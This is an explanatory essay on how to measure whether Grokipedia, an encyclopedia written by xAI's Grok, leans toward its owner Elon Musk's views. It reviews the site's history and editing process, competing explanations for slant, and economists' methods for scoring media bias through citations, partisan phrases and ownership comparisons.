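# Detecting Whether an AI-Written Encyclopedia Is Tilted Toward Its Owner's Views

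## Grokipedia and the question of owner influence

Grokipedia is an English-language online encyclopedia whose articles come from Grok, a large language model. Both are products of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has owned xAI since February 2026. Grokipedia launched on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries, according to Triedman and Mantzarlis in *What did Elon change?* (2025), an early large-scale analysis of the site. By August 2026, its landing page gave a count of more than 6 million.

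Musk holds strong political views and states them often. He presents Grokipedia as a correction to Wikipedia, the volunteer-written encyclopedia, which he considers biased toward the left. Readers may reasonably wonder whether Grokipedia's articles lean toward its owner's opinions. The first step in answering that is to measure whether the text leans at all. The second, which is much harder, is to work out why, since a language model can pick up a lean from many sources besides its owner.

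On 30 September 2025, Musk promised "a massive improvement over Wikipedia" in a post reproduced in Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*. He had already called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and he said the new site's goal was "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". In October he postponed the launch, saying the team still had to "purge out the propaganda". So xAI meant the text to differ politically from Wikipedia's, and Musk has been open about this. His statements don't show what xAI did to achieve it, or whether the result removes a bias or adds one.

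### How Grok produces the articles

On the *All-In* podcast of 31 October 2025, Musk said that his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, quotes him as saying that Grok would also research whatever is publicly available on the internet, fix Wikipedia's mistakes and add context. Grokipedia therefore draws on Wikipedia while competing with it. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 56% of the articles they collected carried Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence, which permits copying with attribution, and that these articles were on average 90% similar to the originals. Grok wrote the rest more freely. Articles often carry the line "Fact-checked by Grok", which means that the same model writes and checks the text.

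Readers cannot edit Grokipedia articles directly, but they can propose changes through a form, and Grok accepts or rejects them. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes a public queue in which each proposal is marked "in review", then "approved" or "rejected", and, if approved, finally "implemented". Grok also proposes changes to its own articles, and an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, published in Columbia Journalism Review, found that it did so increasingly often.

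### Versions and dates

Grokipedia has changed a great deal in its first year, and findings about one period may not hold for another.

| Period | State of the text | Readers' suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October to 20 November 2025 | Version 0.1 | Readers can send them through a form |
| 21 November 2025 to 13 March 2026 | Version 0.2 | Grok reviews them, typically within minutes |
| 14 March to about 24 April 2026 | Version 0.2 after a mass rewrite | Grok goes on reviewing until late April |
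| About 25 April to late September 2026 | Frozen | They pile up without a decision |
| Late September 2026 onward | Updates resume; version 0.3 from 30 September | Grok processes them again |

xAI announced neither the rewrite nor the freeze. DiResta and Robertson inferred the rewrite from damage to the edit log. Suggestions attach to a highlighted passage, and after 14 March many that Grok had once accepted showed up as rejected, with a message that the passage no longer existed. For the freeze they had several kinds of evidence. They found no decision on any suggestion in the three months before they wrote, and 13,002 suggestions sat waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and the body text of every one was the same. The restart came in late September, as Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. The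 Turkish technology magazine behind CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) described Grok rechecking some articles and handling readers' suggestions again by 30 September.

Papers on Grokipedia go out of date quickly as a result. *Epistemic Substitution* (December 2025), which compares the two encyclopedias' sources, describes readers suggesting corrections for review. That was accurate at the time, wrong from late April, and accurate again by October. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, write that Grokipedia has not reviewed user edits since around April. That was true until late September, but they collected their second set of articles on 8 November, after reviews had restarted.

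The date on which researchers collected their Grokipedia articles is a better guide to the text they studied than the version number. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, looked at 1,394 articles on members of government and found that the average length fell from around 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2. They warn that some findings about the earlier text may no longer apply. But version 0.2 lasted ten months and included a mass rewrite, so the articles could have become shorter when the version began in November or during the rewrite in March.

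The freeze also creates gaps that have nothing to do with politics. SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time on 12 June 2026, and weeks later Grokipedia's article on the company still did not mention the sale. Anyone who compared the two encyclopedias that summer by counting missing facts would have included some that Grok had no chance to add.

### Reach beyond its own readers

Grokipedia has few direct readers compared with Wikipedia. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026. Grokipedia's own counter, which DiResta and Robertson queried, shows 83 million views for the article on Barack Obama alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless automated programs account for much of the counter's total.

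Other AI systems matter more here, because a chatbot that cites Grokipedia passes its wording to people who never chose to consult it. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) gives the most recent first-hand count, dated 3 March 2026. Using data from Ahrefs, the search-analytics company where he works, Law found 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers against 24,914,778 of Wikipedia, a ratio of 1 to 70. Most came from ChatGPT and from AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Later papers by DiResta and Robertson (August) and Koch and Posztos (November) repeat the March number.

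AI tools may well cite Grokipedia less now. *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia*, a reading of Ahrefs data by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, reports that daily mentions in Google's AI Overviews fell from 1,000 on 10 January to 132 on 1 April, and that ChatGPT had stopped citing Grokipedia by 28 February. It is a weak source, and its figures fit badly with Law's. It puts ChatGPT at a plateau of about 26 mentions a day, far too few to make up the largest share of Law's total of 356,200. The March count is best treated as a rough order of magnitude. Vlahos and colleagues also point out that future language models may train on Grokipedia's text, which would be a slower route of influence.

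### What supporters and critics say

The case for Grokipedia starts with Wikipedia's choice of sources. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder and one of its best-known critics, says it has a worldview he calls GASP, for globalist, academic, secular and progressive. He argues that partisan bias explains why its editors accept CNN and The Washington Post but avoid The Federalist and The Epoch Times. This summary of his views comes from an opponent, DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. Even some sceptics of Musk's project grant part of the premise. Yasseri (2025), in *Grokipedia*, notes that Wikipedia's volunteers may cite only published material, so its coverage inevitably takes on the biases of the media and universities that produce it. If so, an encyclopedia that draws on a wider range of sources might restore some balance. Adair, who founded PolitiFact and thinks Grokipedia's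 prose is terrible, found that it adds context Wikipedia often lacks; his own Wikipedia biography contains no criticism of his work. Sanger, in *Grokipedia*, a first look at version 0.1, called the writing "OK" and traced several inaccuracies to bad sources.

Critics object to Grokipedia's content and to how xAI runs the site. PolitiFact found that where Grokipedia's wording departs from Wikipedia's, the new material lacks supporting citations or introduces misleading or opinionated claims. McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, sees Grokipedia primarily as an ideological foil to Wikipedia. Yasseri worries that polished prose hides disagreement, whereas Wikipedia's edit histories and discussion pages leave it visible for others to correct. DiResta goes furthest, arguing that the project accomplishes its goal as long as the sources and outcomes are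 palatable to Musk. Only her criticism is directly about the owner, since an encyclopedia could be careless, opaque and one-sided even if its owner never thought about its politics.

### Slant and steering

Two terms distinguish these charges. *Slant* is a systematic lean of a text toward one political side, measured against a stated reference point, so a single bad sentence does not qualify. *Owner-directed steering* is slant that exists because the owner, or people acting for the owner, chose prompts, training, sources or edits to produce it. One can establish slant by comparing enough articles with a reference point, but the articles alone rarely establish steering, because that requires showing what caused the slant.

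An owner can steer an encyclopedia openly and without making its text false. Suppose Wikipedia leans left, and xAI tells Grok to shift the text rightward until it is in the political center. Grokipedia would then lean right relative to Wikipedia because its owner intended it to, but that alone wouldn't show that readers are worse off.

Researchers usually measure slant against a *reference text*. For Grokipedia, this is nearly always the Wikipedia article on the same subject, and the two articles form a *matched pair*. The reference text may itself be slanted.

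### Six explanations for a lean

If Grokipedia's articles do lean, at least six things could be responsible. Each would leave a somewhat different trace.

| Explanation | How it would work | Pattern it predicts in the text |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's instructions | xAI writes prompts, trains Grok or edits articles so as to favour certain views | The lean is strongest where Musk has a personal stake or a known opinion, including opinions that most conservatives do not share |
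| Training data | Grok absorbs the leanings of the text it learned from | Other models with similar training data lean the same way when they write encyclopedia articles |
| Choice of sources | Grok draws on outlets that favour one side | The lean follows the citations, and shrinks where both encyclopedias cite the same sources |
| What readers want | xAI or Grok adapts the text to its audience | The lean is strongest on pages that attract readers, or suggested edits, from one side |
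| Amplification | Grok writes about each person or group in the voice of its own side | Left subjects read further left and right subjects further right, with little shift on average |
| Plain error | Grok confuses people, misreads sources or invents facts | Mistakes point in both directions and are as common on unpolitical subjects |

Training data does not easily explain a rightward lean. Yasseri cites a test that put 2,500 political questions to each of four leading models, in which Grok was the most neutral but still left of centre. On that result, training data alone would produce a mildly left-leaning encyclopedia, though it could still sit to the right of Wikipedia if Wikipedia is further left than Grok.

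A good check would be to have other models write the same articles. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) comes close to this. It is a site of about a million articles generated by several language models, with a panel on each article for comparing them. If models with no connection to Musk also write politicians' biographies with Grokipedia's peculiarities, the peculiarities probably belong to language models in general. The comparison is imperfect because *LLMPEDIA* is designed to show what the models have stored from training, while Grok starts from a Wikipedia article and searches the web.

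Source choice is hard to classify because it can be a cause of tilt in its own right or the means by which an owner steers, and citation counts alone can't show which. A writer in Prospect found that 23 of the 98 citations in Grokipedia's article about him led to his personal website, compared with 3 of 29 in Wikipedia's. Wikipedia discourages such self-sourcing, while Grok apparently favors it over the mainstream press. In one writer's biography, this preference has no obvious political slant. If it extended to politicians, though, each article would tend to give its subject's own account of events, which would look a lot like amplification. And if xAI told Grok to treat mainstream news as unreliable because Musk distrusts it, the same citations would be evidence of steering.

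Of the six explanations, reader demand is the least developed for Grokipedia, although researchers have long studied it in newspapers. Koch and Posztos note that economists and political scientists have traced media bias both to readers' demand and to owners' choices. A newspaper can tailor its coverage to its city, but Grokipedia shows everyone the same article, so demand would have to work through xAI's guess about its audience or through the edits that readers propose.

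Plain errors are common in Grokipedia. Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, found two articles under his name. One merged him with a baseball coach who died in 2002 and credited him with 19 years in the minor leagues, a mistake that nobody's politics would explain. He counted 32 errors in the other article, which was about him.

Errors on political subjects are harder to explain, as DiResta's own entry shows. It said that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She says this was a fabrication that a commentator spread and another writer repeated in testimony to Congress. Here Grok relied on a bad partisan source. The entry also linked her team to Twitter's decisions about stories on Hunter Biden's laptop. She says even the testimony did not allege this, so Grok seems to have invented it. Grok corrected the entry about two weeks after she complained. A reader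 who did not know this background might well have taken the original entry for Musk's view of disinformation researchers, and it is consistent with that too. Distinguishing between these explanations requires more than one entry. It requires many articles, chosen so that each explanation predicts something different about them.

### The problem of the reference point

Soon after the launch, Michigan Public (2025) noted that Wikipedia's article on Grokipedia reports critics' complaints of right-leaning views. Musk says Wikipedia leans left. Comparing the two encyclopedias' texts cannot show who is right.

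Put both articles of a matched pair on a left-right scale, where higher numbers are further right. Let G be Grokipedia's position, W Wikipedia's, and C the position of a perfectly neutral article, which nobody can observe. A researcher measures the gap G − W. The slant of Grokipedia relative to neutrality is G − C, and

G − C = (G − W) + (W − C).

The last term is Wikipedia's own slant. If Grokipedia measures 2 points to the right of Wikipedia, its distance from neutral depends on where Wikipedia sits. If Wikipedia is neutral, Grokipedia is 2 points right of neutral. If Wikipedia is 2 points left of neutral, Grokipedia is neutral. If Wikipedia is 1 point left, the two are equally far from neutral. The measured gap is the same in all three cases, so a larger sample would make the estimate of the gap more precise but wouldn't show which case is true.

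Copying makes the comparison with Wikipedia even less reliable, because where Grok copied an article nearly word for word, the two texts share any slant and the gap between them is close to zero. Law compared 10,000 pairs of articles and found a median similarity of 0.831, while Grokipedia pages paired with random Wikipedia pages average about 0.62 on the same measure. The average gap over the whole encyclopedia may therefore look reassuringly small, since it mixes many near-copies with a smaller number of real rewrites.

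One response is to measure ideology with data from outside both encyclopedias. Koch and Posztos use politicians' roll call votes in Congress, and Vlahos and colleagues use experts' ratings of political parties. This keeps the researchers from judging a politician's ideology by the texts they are testing. However, these scores show how conservative a politician or party is, not how a neutral article about them should read.

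Another method is to define neutrality and have a judge apply the definition to each text separately. Vlahos and colleagues did this with four language models as judges. They took their definition from Wikipedia's neutrality rule, explaining that Grokipedia offers none of its own. One objection is that this judges Wikipedia by its own standard, so they removed the definition and repeated the ratings on 100 matched pairs. The judges gave the same label 86.25% of the time, and in 95.8% of cases the rating did not flip between favourable and unfavourable. The wording of the definition evidently made little difference. But removing it does not fully answer the objection, since all four models were presumably trained on Wikipedia and may have learned from it what a neutral article sounds like.

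Another method avoids the need for C by subtracting the average gap for liberal politicians from the average gap for conservative ones. If Wikipedia is off centre by the same amount for both groups, its slant cancels, and the remainder is a difference in how Grokipedia treats them. But Wikipedia's critics allege that it is harder on conservatives, and if they are right, its slant does not cancel.

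The assumption that Wikipedia treats both groups alike is easier to accept when the groups are similar. Koch and Posztos compare Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee spent money with Republicans in similarly contested races where it did not. Wikipedia may be unfair to Republicans, but there is little reason to expect it to be more unfair to the ones Musk paid to support. This kind of comparison can test for the owner's influence without first agreeing on where the political centre lies.

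## How economists measure slant in text and sources

Measuring the gap between two articles requires a way to place each one on a left-right scale. Economists and political scientists worked on this for newspapers and television long before Grokipedia existed. Most base the scale on politicians, whose votes and election results are public, and then work out which politicians an outlet most resembles.

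### Citations of think tanks

Groseclose and Milyo (2005), in *A Measure of Media Bias*, counted how often 20 American news outlets cited think tanks and policy groups, and how often members of Congress cited the same groups in speeches. Each member had a score based on ratings by Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal advocacy group that grades roll call votes. Higher scores are more liberal, the reverse of the scale in the previous section. The average Republican scored 16.1 and the average Democrat 84.3.

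If there were only two think tanks and the *New York Times* cited the first twice as often as the second, it would get the same score as a member of Congress who cited them in that ratio, without anyone having to decide whether either think tank is liberal.

For more than two, Groseclose and Milyo used a choice model. Suppose a member i, with ADA score xᵢ, is about to cite a think tank. The benefit of citing think tank j is

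aⱼ + bⱼxᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here aⱼ is the think tank's general appeal, such as a reputation for good research, bⱼ is how much that appeal grows as the speaker becomes more liberal, and eᵢⱼ is chance. The member cites whichever think tank offers the largest benefit. Under a standard assumption about the chance term, the probability that member i cites think tank j is

P(i cites j) = exp(aⱼ + bⱼxᵢ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ + bₖxᵢ),

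where the sum runs over all the think tanks. A news outlet follows the same formula, with the same a's and b's, except that an unknown score c replaces xᵢ. The speeches in Congress reveal the a's and b's, because the members' scores are known, and the outlet's citations then reveal c. Groseclose and Milyo estimated everything together, choosing the values that made the observed citations most probable.

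The two-think-tank case shows how the last step works. Dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives ln(P₁/P₂) = (a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)c, and therefore

c = [ln(P₁/P₂) − (a₁ − a₂)] / (b₁ − b₂).

Groseclose and Milyo left out editorials, as well as citations that criticized a think tank or gave it a political label. Eighteen of the 20 outlets scored to the left of 50.1, the study's estimate for the centrist American voter. The *New York Times* and *CBS Evening News* both scored 73.7, Fox News' *Special Report* 39.7 and the *Washington Times* 35.4. The *Wall Street Journal* scored as the most liberal, at 85.1, though its score is based on four months of articles. Groseclose and Milyo defend this surprising result by noting that they scored only the paper's news pages, and that a separate study of economic headlines had also put it near the liberal end.

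The weak point is the assumption that journalists and politicians share the same a's. *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?* (Nyhan 2012) gives several reasons to doubt it. Reporters often want a technical expert, and if more of the recognized experts work at left-of-center groups, reporters will cite those groups more than a politician with the same views would. The conservative Heritage Foundation puts much of its effort into influencing legislators. If that effort succeeds, Congress cites Heritage more than the press does, and the model counts the difference as a sign of liberal journalists. The samples also cover different periods. The speeches span ten years, while the *New York Times* sample spans less than one, mostly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Reporters were then quoting Bush administration officials constantly, and a reporter who balanced an official with someone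 from Amnesty International would have added only the Amnesty citation to the data.

The formula can be used to estimate how much this could matter. Groseclose and Milyo estimated b at 0.038 for the Brookings Institution and 0.026 for the more conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a difference of 0.012. If these were the only two think tanks, and journalists respected Brookings enough to cite it 13% more often, relative to AEI, than politicians with the same views would, the outlet's score would move about ln(1.13)/0.012, or 10 points, in the liberal direction. In the full model such errors partly cancel, unless the groups that journalists respect are mostly on one side, as Nyhan suspects.

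Groseclose and Milyo tried to rule this out by controlling for signs of scholarly quality, such as whether a group's staff have titles like "fellow". The controls moved the average score by less than three points. Nyhan replies that conservative groups have copied these trappings, so the controls put the Family Research Council in the same category as the RAND Corporation. The controls look too crude to settle the matter. The average outlet was 12.5 points left of center and would still be left of center after correcting a modest error, but it isn't clear that the error is modest.

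Scoring Grokipedia by its citations would have the same problem, since Grok's apparent tendency to cite personal websites may have nothing to do with politics.

### Partisan phrases

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) compared words instead of citations. Its best-known example is the American tax on inherited wealth. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Newspapers differed in the same way. The *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative *Washington Times* used it only 1.3 times as often.

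They did not pick such phrases by hand. They counted every two- and three-word phrase in the 2005 record of Congress, dropped those that newspapers use almost never or all the time, and ranked the rest by a version of the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = (RD′ − DR′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)].

R and D count how often Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and R′ and D′ count how often they used all other phrases of the same length. The statistic is large when the parties use a phrase at different rates and use it often enough for the difference to be convincing. A simple ratio would be worse, because a phrase used once by one Republican and never by a Democrat would top the list. Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 1,000 highest-ranking phrases.

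Next they measured how the use of each phrase changes with ideology. For ideology they used the share of the vote that George W. Bush won in the member's constituency in 2004. Let y be that share and f the phrase's share of all the member's uses of the 1,000 phrases. For each phrase p, they fitted a straight line across the members of Congress:

fₚ = aₚ + bₚy.

A newspaper has phrase shares but no constituency, so they ran the relationship backwards and looked for the value of y that best fits the newspaper's phrases:

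ŷ = Σ bₚ(fₚ − aₚ) / Σ bₚ².

This toy example uses three phrases and invented counts. Each of three members of Congress uses the phrases 100 times in total, and a newspaper uses them 200 times.

| Phrase | Member, Bush share 30% | Member, Bush share 50% | Member, Bush share 70% | a | b | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "death tax" | 10 | 30 | 50 | −0.200 | 1.00 | 40 |
| "estate tax" | 55 | 40 | 25 | 0.775 | −0.75 | 100 |
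| "minimum wage" | 35 | 30 | 25 | 0.425 | −0.25 | 60 |

The newspaper's phrase shares are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. Subtracting the a's leaves 0.400, −0.275 and −0.125. Multiplying each by its b and adding gives 0.400 + 0.206 + 0.031 = 0.637. The squared b's add up to 1 + 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 1.625, so ŷ = 0.637/1.625, or about 0.39. This means the newspaper's language resembles that of a member of Congress whose constituency gave Bush about 39% of the vote.

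On its own, "death tax" would give an estimate of 40%, "estate tax" 37% and "minimum wage" 50%. The formula averages these estimates with weights proportional to b², so "minimum wage" has a weight of only 4% because it hardly separates the members.

Gentzkow and Shapiro scored 433 newspapers this way to find out why newspapers differ. They attributed only about 4% of the variation to owners, a statistically insignificant share. The scores are noisy. When the researchers applied the formula to members of Congress, whose ideology they knew, its estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with actual ideology. Squaring that gives 37%, so if the formula is equally accurate for newspapers, about 63% of the variation in their scores is noise. The newspaper scores had a correlation of 0.40 with readers' own ratings.

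Groseclose has cited the agreement between the phrase index and the think tank method as support for his results, but only six outlets have scores from both, which is too few to tell us much. Nyhan shows that the agreement depends heavily on which outlets are included. The correlation is 0.36 for all six, 0.94 without the *Wall Street Journal*, and −0.90 if the *Washington Times* is dropped instead. Nyhan still regards the phrase method as the better starting point.

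### Partisanship that appears by chance

Some questions about slant concern how much two bodies of text differ, such as whether Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans and Democrats differ more in their language than Wikipedia's do. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, studied this kind of question for speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2016 and showed that the obvious way of answering it gives badly wrong results.

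They define partisanship as how well a listener could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. Let rⱼ be the probability that a Republican chooses phrase j, and dⱼ the probability that a Democrat does. A listener who starts with even odds and hears phrase j should believe that the speaker is Republican with probability

ρⱼ = rⱼ / (rⱼ + dⱼ).

Partisanship π is the probability that the listener assigns, on average, to the speaker's true party:

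π = ½ Σ rⱼρⱼ + ½ Σ dⱼ(1 − ρⱼ).

If the parties speak identically, π is ½. If they share no phrases, it is 1.

Estimating π by plugging in the observed frequencies biases it upward, because most phrases are rare. If a phrase appears only once in the whole record, its estimated ρ is exactly 1 or 0, depending on the speaker's party. The phrase then seems to identify party perfectly, even if both parties are equally likely to use it. A chance surplus of Republican uses also raises the estimates of both rⱼ and ρⱼ, so the errors do not cancel when the formula combines them.

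A simplified case gives a sense of the size. Suppose both parties speak equally often and draw at random from the same list of equally likely phrases, so that the true value is ½. If each phrase comes up λ times per party on average, the plug-in estimate will be about

½ + (1 − e^(−2λ)) / (4λ).

With ten uses per party, the estimate is 0.525, a tolerable error. With one use per party, it is 0.72, so a researcher would report strong partisanship between two groups that speak exactly alike.

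Gentzkow and colleagues offer two corrections. The first is a leave-out estimator. To judge how revealing a speaker's phrases are, it uses a ρ calculated from everybody else's speech:

π (leave-out) = ½ × average over Republicans i of Σ fᵢⱼρⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ + ½ × average over Democrats i of Σ fᵢⱼ(1 − ρⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾).

Here fᵢⱼ is phrase j's share of speaker i's phrases, and the superscript (−i) means that the calculation omits speaker i, so a speaker's chance word choices no longer count as evidence about that speaker's party. The second correction, which they prefer, fits a statistical model with a party effect for every phrase and penalizes each effect that differs from zero. An effect stays nonzero only if the data support it strongly enough to outweigh the penalty. This version can also adjust for characteristics such as the speaker's home state, so that it does not treat regional vocabulary as party vocabulary.

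To check the corrections, they shuffled the party labels at random, so the true answer was ½. The plug-in estimate stayed far above ½, while both corrected estimates came out close to it. The plug-in estimate also showed speech in Congress as no more partisan in recent years than in the past. The corrected estimate implied that a listener hearing a one-minute speech would have assigned a 54% probability to the speaker's true party in the 1870s, 57% around 1990 and 73% by 2007–2009. The large amount of text did not remove the bias, because the 287 million phrases in their data included 508,352 different ones. A significant bias remained even after they excluded 99% of the phrases.

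The bias grows as the amount of text shrinks, so it can distort comparisons between encyclopedias. In the simplified case above, the shrinking of Grokipedia's articles on members of government would reduce a phrase's appearances from 2.4 per party to one, raising the plug-in estimate from 0.60 to 0.72. Grokipedia would look more partisan when it had only become shorter. Similarly, when two encyclopedias are compared, the one with shorter articles will tend to look more partisan.

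An average left-right gap between matched articles is safer. Chance errors in this score go in both directions and tend to cancel over many pairs, although short articles still make each score less precise. The errors do not cancel in measures of distance, or when researchers choose their partisan phrases from the same articles they score. Koch and Posztos avoided the second problem by using phrases from Congress. They found typical Republican phrases more frequent in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans but not in those of Democrats. Shuffling the party labels is a simple check in any such study. Taking random samples of equal size from both encyclopedias also helps, though it makes the bias similar in the two without removing it.

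### Choosing what to cover

An outlet can lean heavily without using partisan phrases, by choosing what to report. Groseclose and Milyo think omissions far outnumber false statements in the news. In March 2002 the *New York Times* reported that the tax authorities were auditing more of the working poor and fewer people with incomes above $100,000. None of the centrist and right-leaning outlets in their sample mentioned this. The same month, the *Washington Times* reported that Congress had set aside $304,000 to restore opera houses, and no other outlet in the sample did. Both stories were accurate, but the first appeals more to liberals and the second to conservatives.

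Measuring selection requires a list of what an outlet could have covered. Groseclose and Milyo doubt that anyone can draw one up for general news, since it would require knowing, for example, what share of all possible stories should be about corporate fraud. One solution is to let outsiders supply the list. In a 2004 book that they describe, James Hamilton used the roll call votes that the liberal ADA and the American Conservative Union each chose for their annual scorecards. He counted how many votes from each group's list the three big television networks covered between 1969 and 1998. All three covered votes on the ADA's list more often, and CBS had the largest difference.

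Coverage of two parties may also differ because the facts differ. If one party has more scandals, a fair newspaper will report more of them. In another study that Groseclose and Milyo discuss, Lott and Hassett dealt with a similar problem in economic news by controlling for the official figures behind each headline. Nine of the ten newspapers they examined were still more likely to print a negative headline when the president was a Republican.

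Subject matter can also make an outlet look neutral. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 400,000 news episodes from six American stations. ABC, CBS and NBC scored close to neutral, partly because they spent about three-quarters of their airtime on crime and miscellaneous subjects, which are the least partisan subjects on every station. Gentzkow and colleagues found that in Congress, by contrast, a speaker's choice of topic reveals much less about the speaker's party than the choice of words within a topic.

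Selection should be easier to measure in encyclopedias than in the news, because both articles in a matched pair cover the same subject. A researcher could list politicians' scandals from court records and ethics investigations and check which of them each article mentions. The test would be whether Grokipedia adds more of the Democrats' scandals than of the Republicans'. Comparing the parties matters because a longer article has room for more scandals of every kind.

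Existing work on Grokipedia partly tests whether it tilts toward Elon Musk's views. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) measures the fractions of sentences in an article's opening section that praise the subject and that deal with disputes. The balance changes for particular figures, but the overall narrative inherited from Wikipedia stays mostly intact. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis give two examples. Grokipedia's introduction to Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, mentions the backlash after she called Israel a racist state. Its article on Keir Starmer, the British politician, includes criticism of his record on child abuse cases as chief prosecutor, which Musk has also made. The Starmer example is suggestive, but his other opponents have made the same criticism, and Grok could have picked it up from them. Triedman and Mantzarlis also chose both articles because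 they differed so much from Wikipedia's, so the examples don't show how common such differences are.

### Language models in place of phrase counts

Counting phrases from a list misses sarcasm, context and anything that isn't on the list. Several recent papers use language models instead and compare the results with human judgment.

The most thorough comparison is by Dutta and colleagues. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate television transcripts of about 800 words from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and three trained research assistants rated 250 of the same transcripts. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the average human rating, and it agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with one another. A phrase-based model trained on speeches in Congress scored only 0.225, although it had scored 0.85 on congressional speech. The method of Gentzkow, Shapiro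 and Taddy scored 0.819. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the language of Congress transfers poorly to television, which is a narrower criticism than saying that phrase counts don't work.

GPT-4o may have political leanings, and the research assistants may share them. Dutta and colleagues therefore repeated the ratings with four other models, including xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Some models rated the transcripts further left overall than others, but each model's ratings matched the human ratings about as well as GPT-4o's did, and the main differences between stations remained. This is encouraging for matched pairs of articles, because the same model can rate both and the difference between the scores matters more than the scores themselves.

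Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, also measure slant by reference to politicians. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict which party's politicians had shared a news article on Twitter, then applied it to more than 9 million newspaper articles. Its ratings matched those of human coders substantially better than earlier methods based on word counts did.

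Phrase counts are still useful. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) tests partisan terms from Congress on a million articles from 48 news outlets, grouped by outlet and year. The results correlate at 0.80 with ratings from AllSides, which classifies outlets from left to right. The correlation was only 0.225 for five minutes of television, probably in large part because a year of a newspaper contains far more text, though written news may also be closer to the language of Congress. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) applies the phrase index to online comments, as other researchers have to Wikipedia articles. In the comments, the index correlates positively but only modestly with seven machine-learning measures, and the paper keeps it because readers can see which phrases produced a score.

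This suggests measuring slant in encyclopedias with phrase counts for large groups of articles and language models for single articles. But none of these tests used encyclopedia articles, so either method would need a new comparison with human readers.

### What these methods assume

The older methods base their scale on what politicians do, which isn't always what one would expect. Groseclose and Milyo's data give the American Civil Liberties Union a score of 49.8, almost exactly in the center, though most Americans would call it liberal. It had opposed a campaign finance bill, and conservatives liked to point this out. One Republican senator, Mitch McConnell, accounted for more than an eighth of its citations in Congress. Without his citations, its score rises to 55.9.

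The party that favors a phrase can also change over time. Gentzkow and colleagues found that "tax relief" and "minimum wage" had each switched between the parties before becoming strongly partisan in the 1990s and 2000s. An encyclopedia covers people and events from every period, so a phrase list from 2005 may be of little use for measuring slant in an article on the 1950s or on 2026.

The methods also treat resemblance to a party's language as a sign of slant, which it often is, but sometimes the subject requires the words. Gentzkow and Shapiro dropped one newspaper, the *Chicago Defender*, because its score lay more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of this came from a single phrase, "African American", which is a strong sign of a liberal speaker in Congress. Similarly, a neutral biography of a senator who campaigned to repeal the "death tax" will probably contain that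 phrase. Comparing matched articles removes much of this problem but not all of it, because one article may devote more space to the senator's tax campaign.

The scales also have no fixed point that represents unbiased reporting. Gentzkow and Shapiro say that their index compares newspapers with one another, not with unbiased reporting. Groseclose and Milyo do define a center, using average scores in Congress in the late 1990s. When they use Congress from 1975 to 1994 instead, the center moves from 50.1 to 54.0, and *Special Report* falls from fifth most centrist outlet to fifteenth, even though its coverage is the same. Nyhan adds that under this definition news outlets would have to adjust their citations after every big election to stay unbiased, and that on some questions the facts favor one side.

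A phrase index can also miss slant in Grokipedia because its owner's interests don't always match either party's. An article could flatter one of Musk's companies in language that Republicans and Democrats use equally often, and the index would score it as neutral.

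## How studies of media ownership isolate the owner

An outlet that leans the same way as its owner may have leaned that way before the owner bought it. Conservative investors may prefer to buy conservative newspapers. Those newspapers also tend to serve conservative towns, where even an owner with no political views would keep them conservative to sell copies. To separate out the owner's influence, researchers either compare many outlets under many owners or follow an outlet as it changes hands.

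### Newspapers under the same owner

Gentzkow and Shapiro used their index of partisan phrases to compare newspapers across owners. If owners impose their politics, newspapers in the same chain should have similar slants. A newspaper's slant had a correlation of 0.29 with the average slant of its owner's other papers, but chains tend to buy papers close together, in places with similar politics. After adjusting for the state and the local vote in the 2004 presidential election, the correlation fell to 0.09, which is small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.11).

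Their model of how a newspaper's slant comes about is

y = ρ₀ + ρ₁ × ideal + μ.

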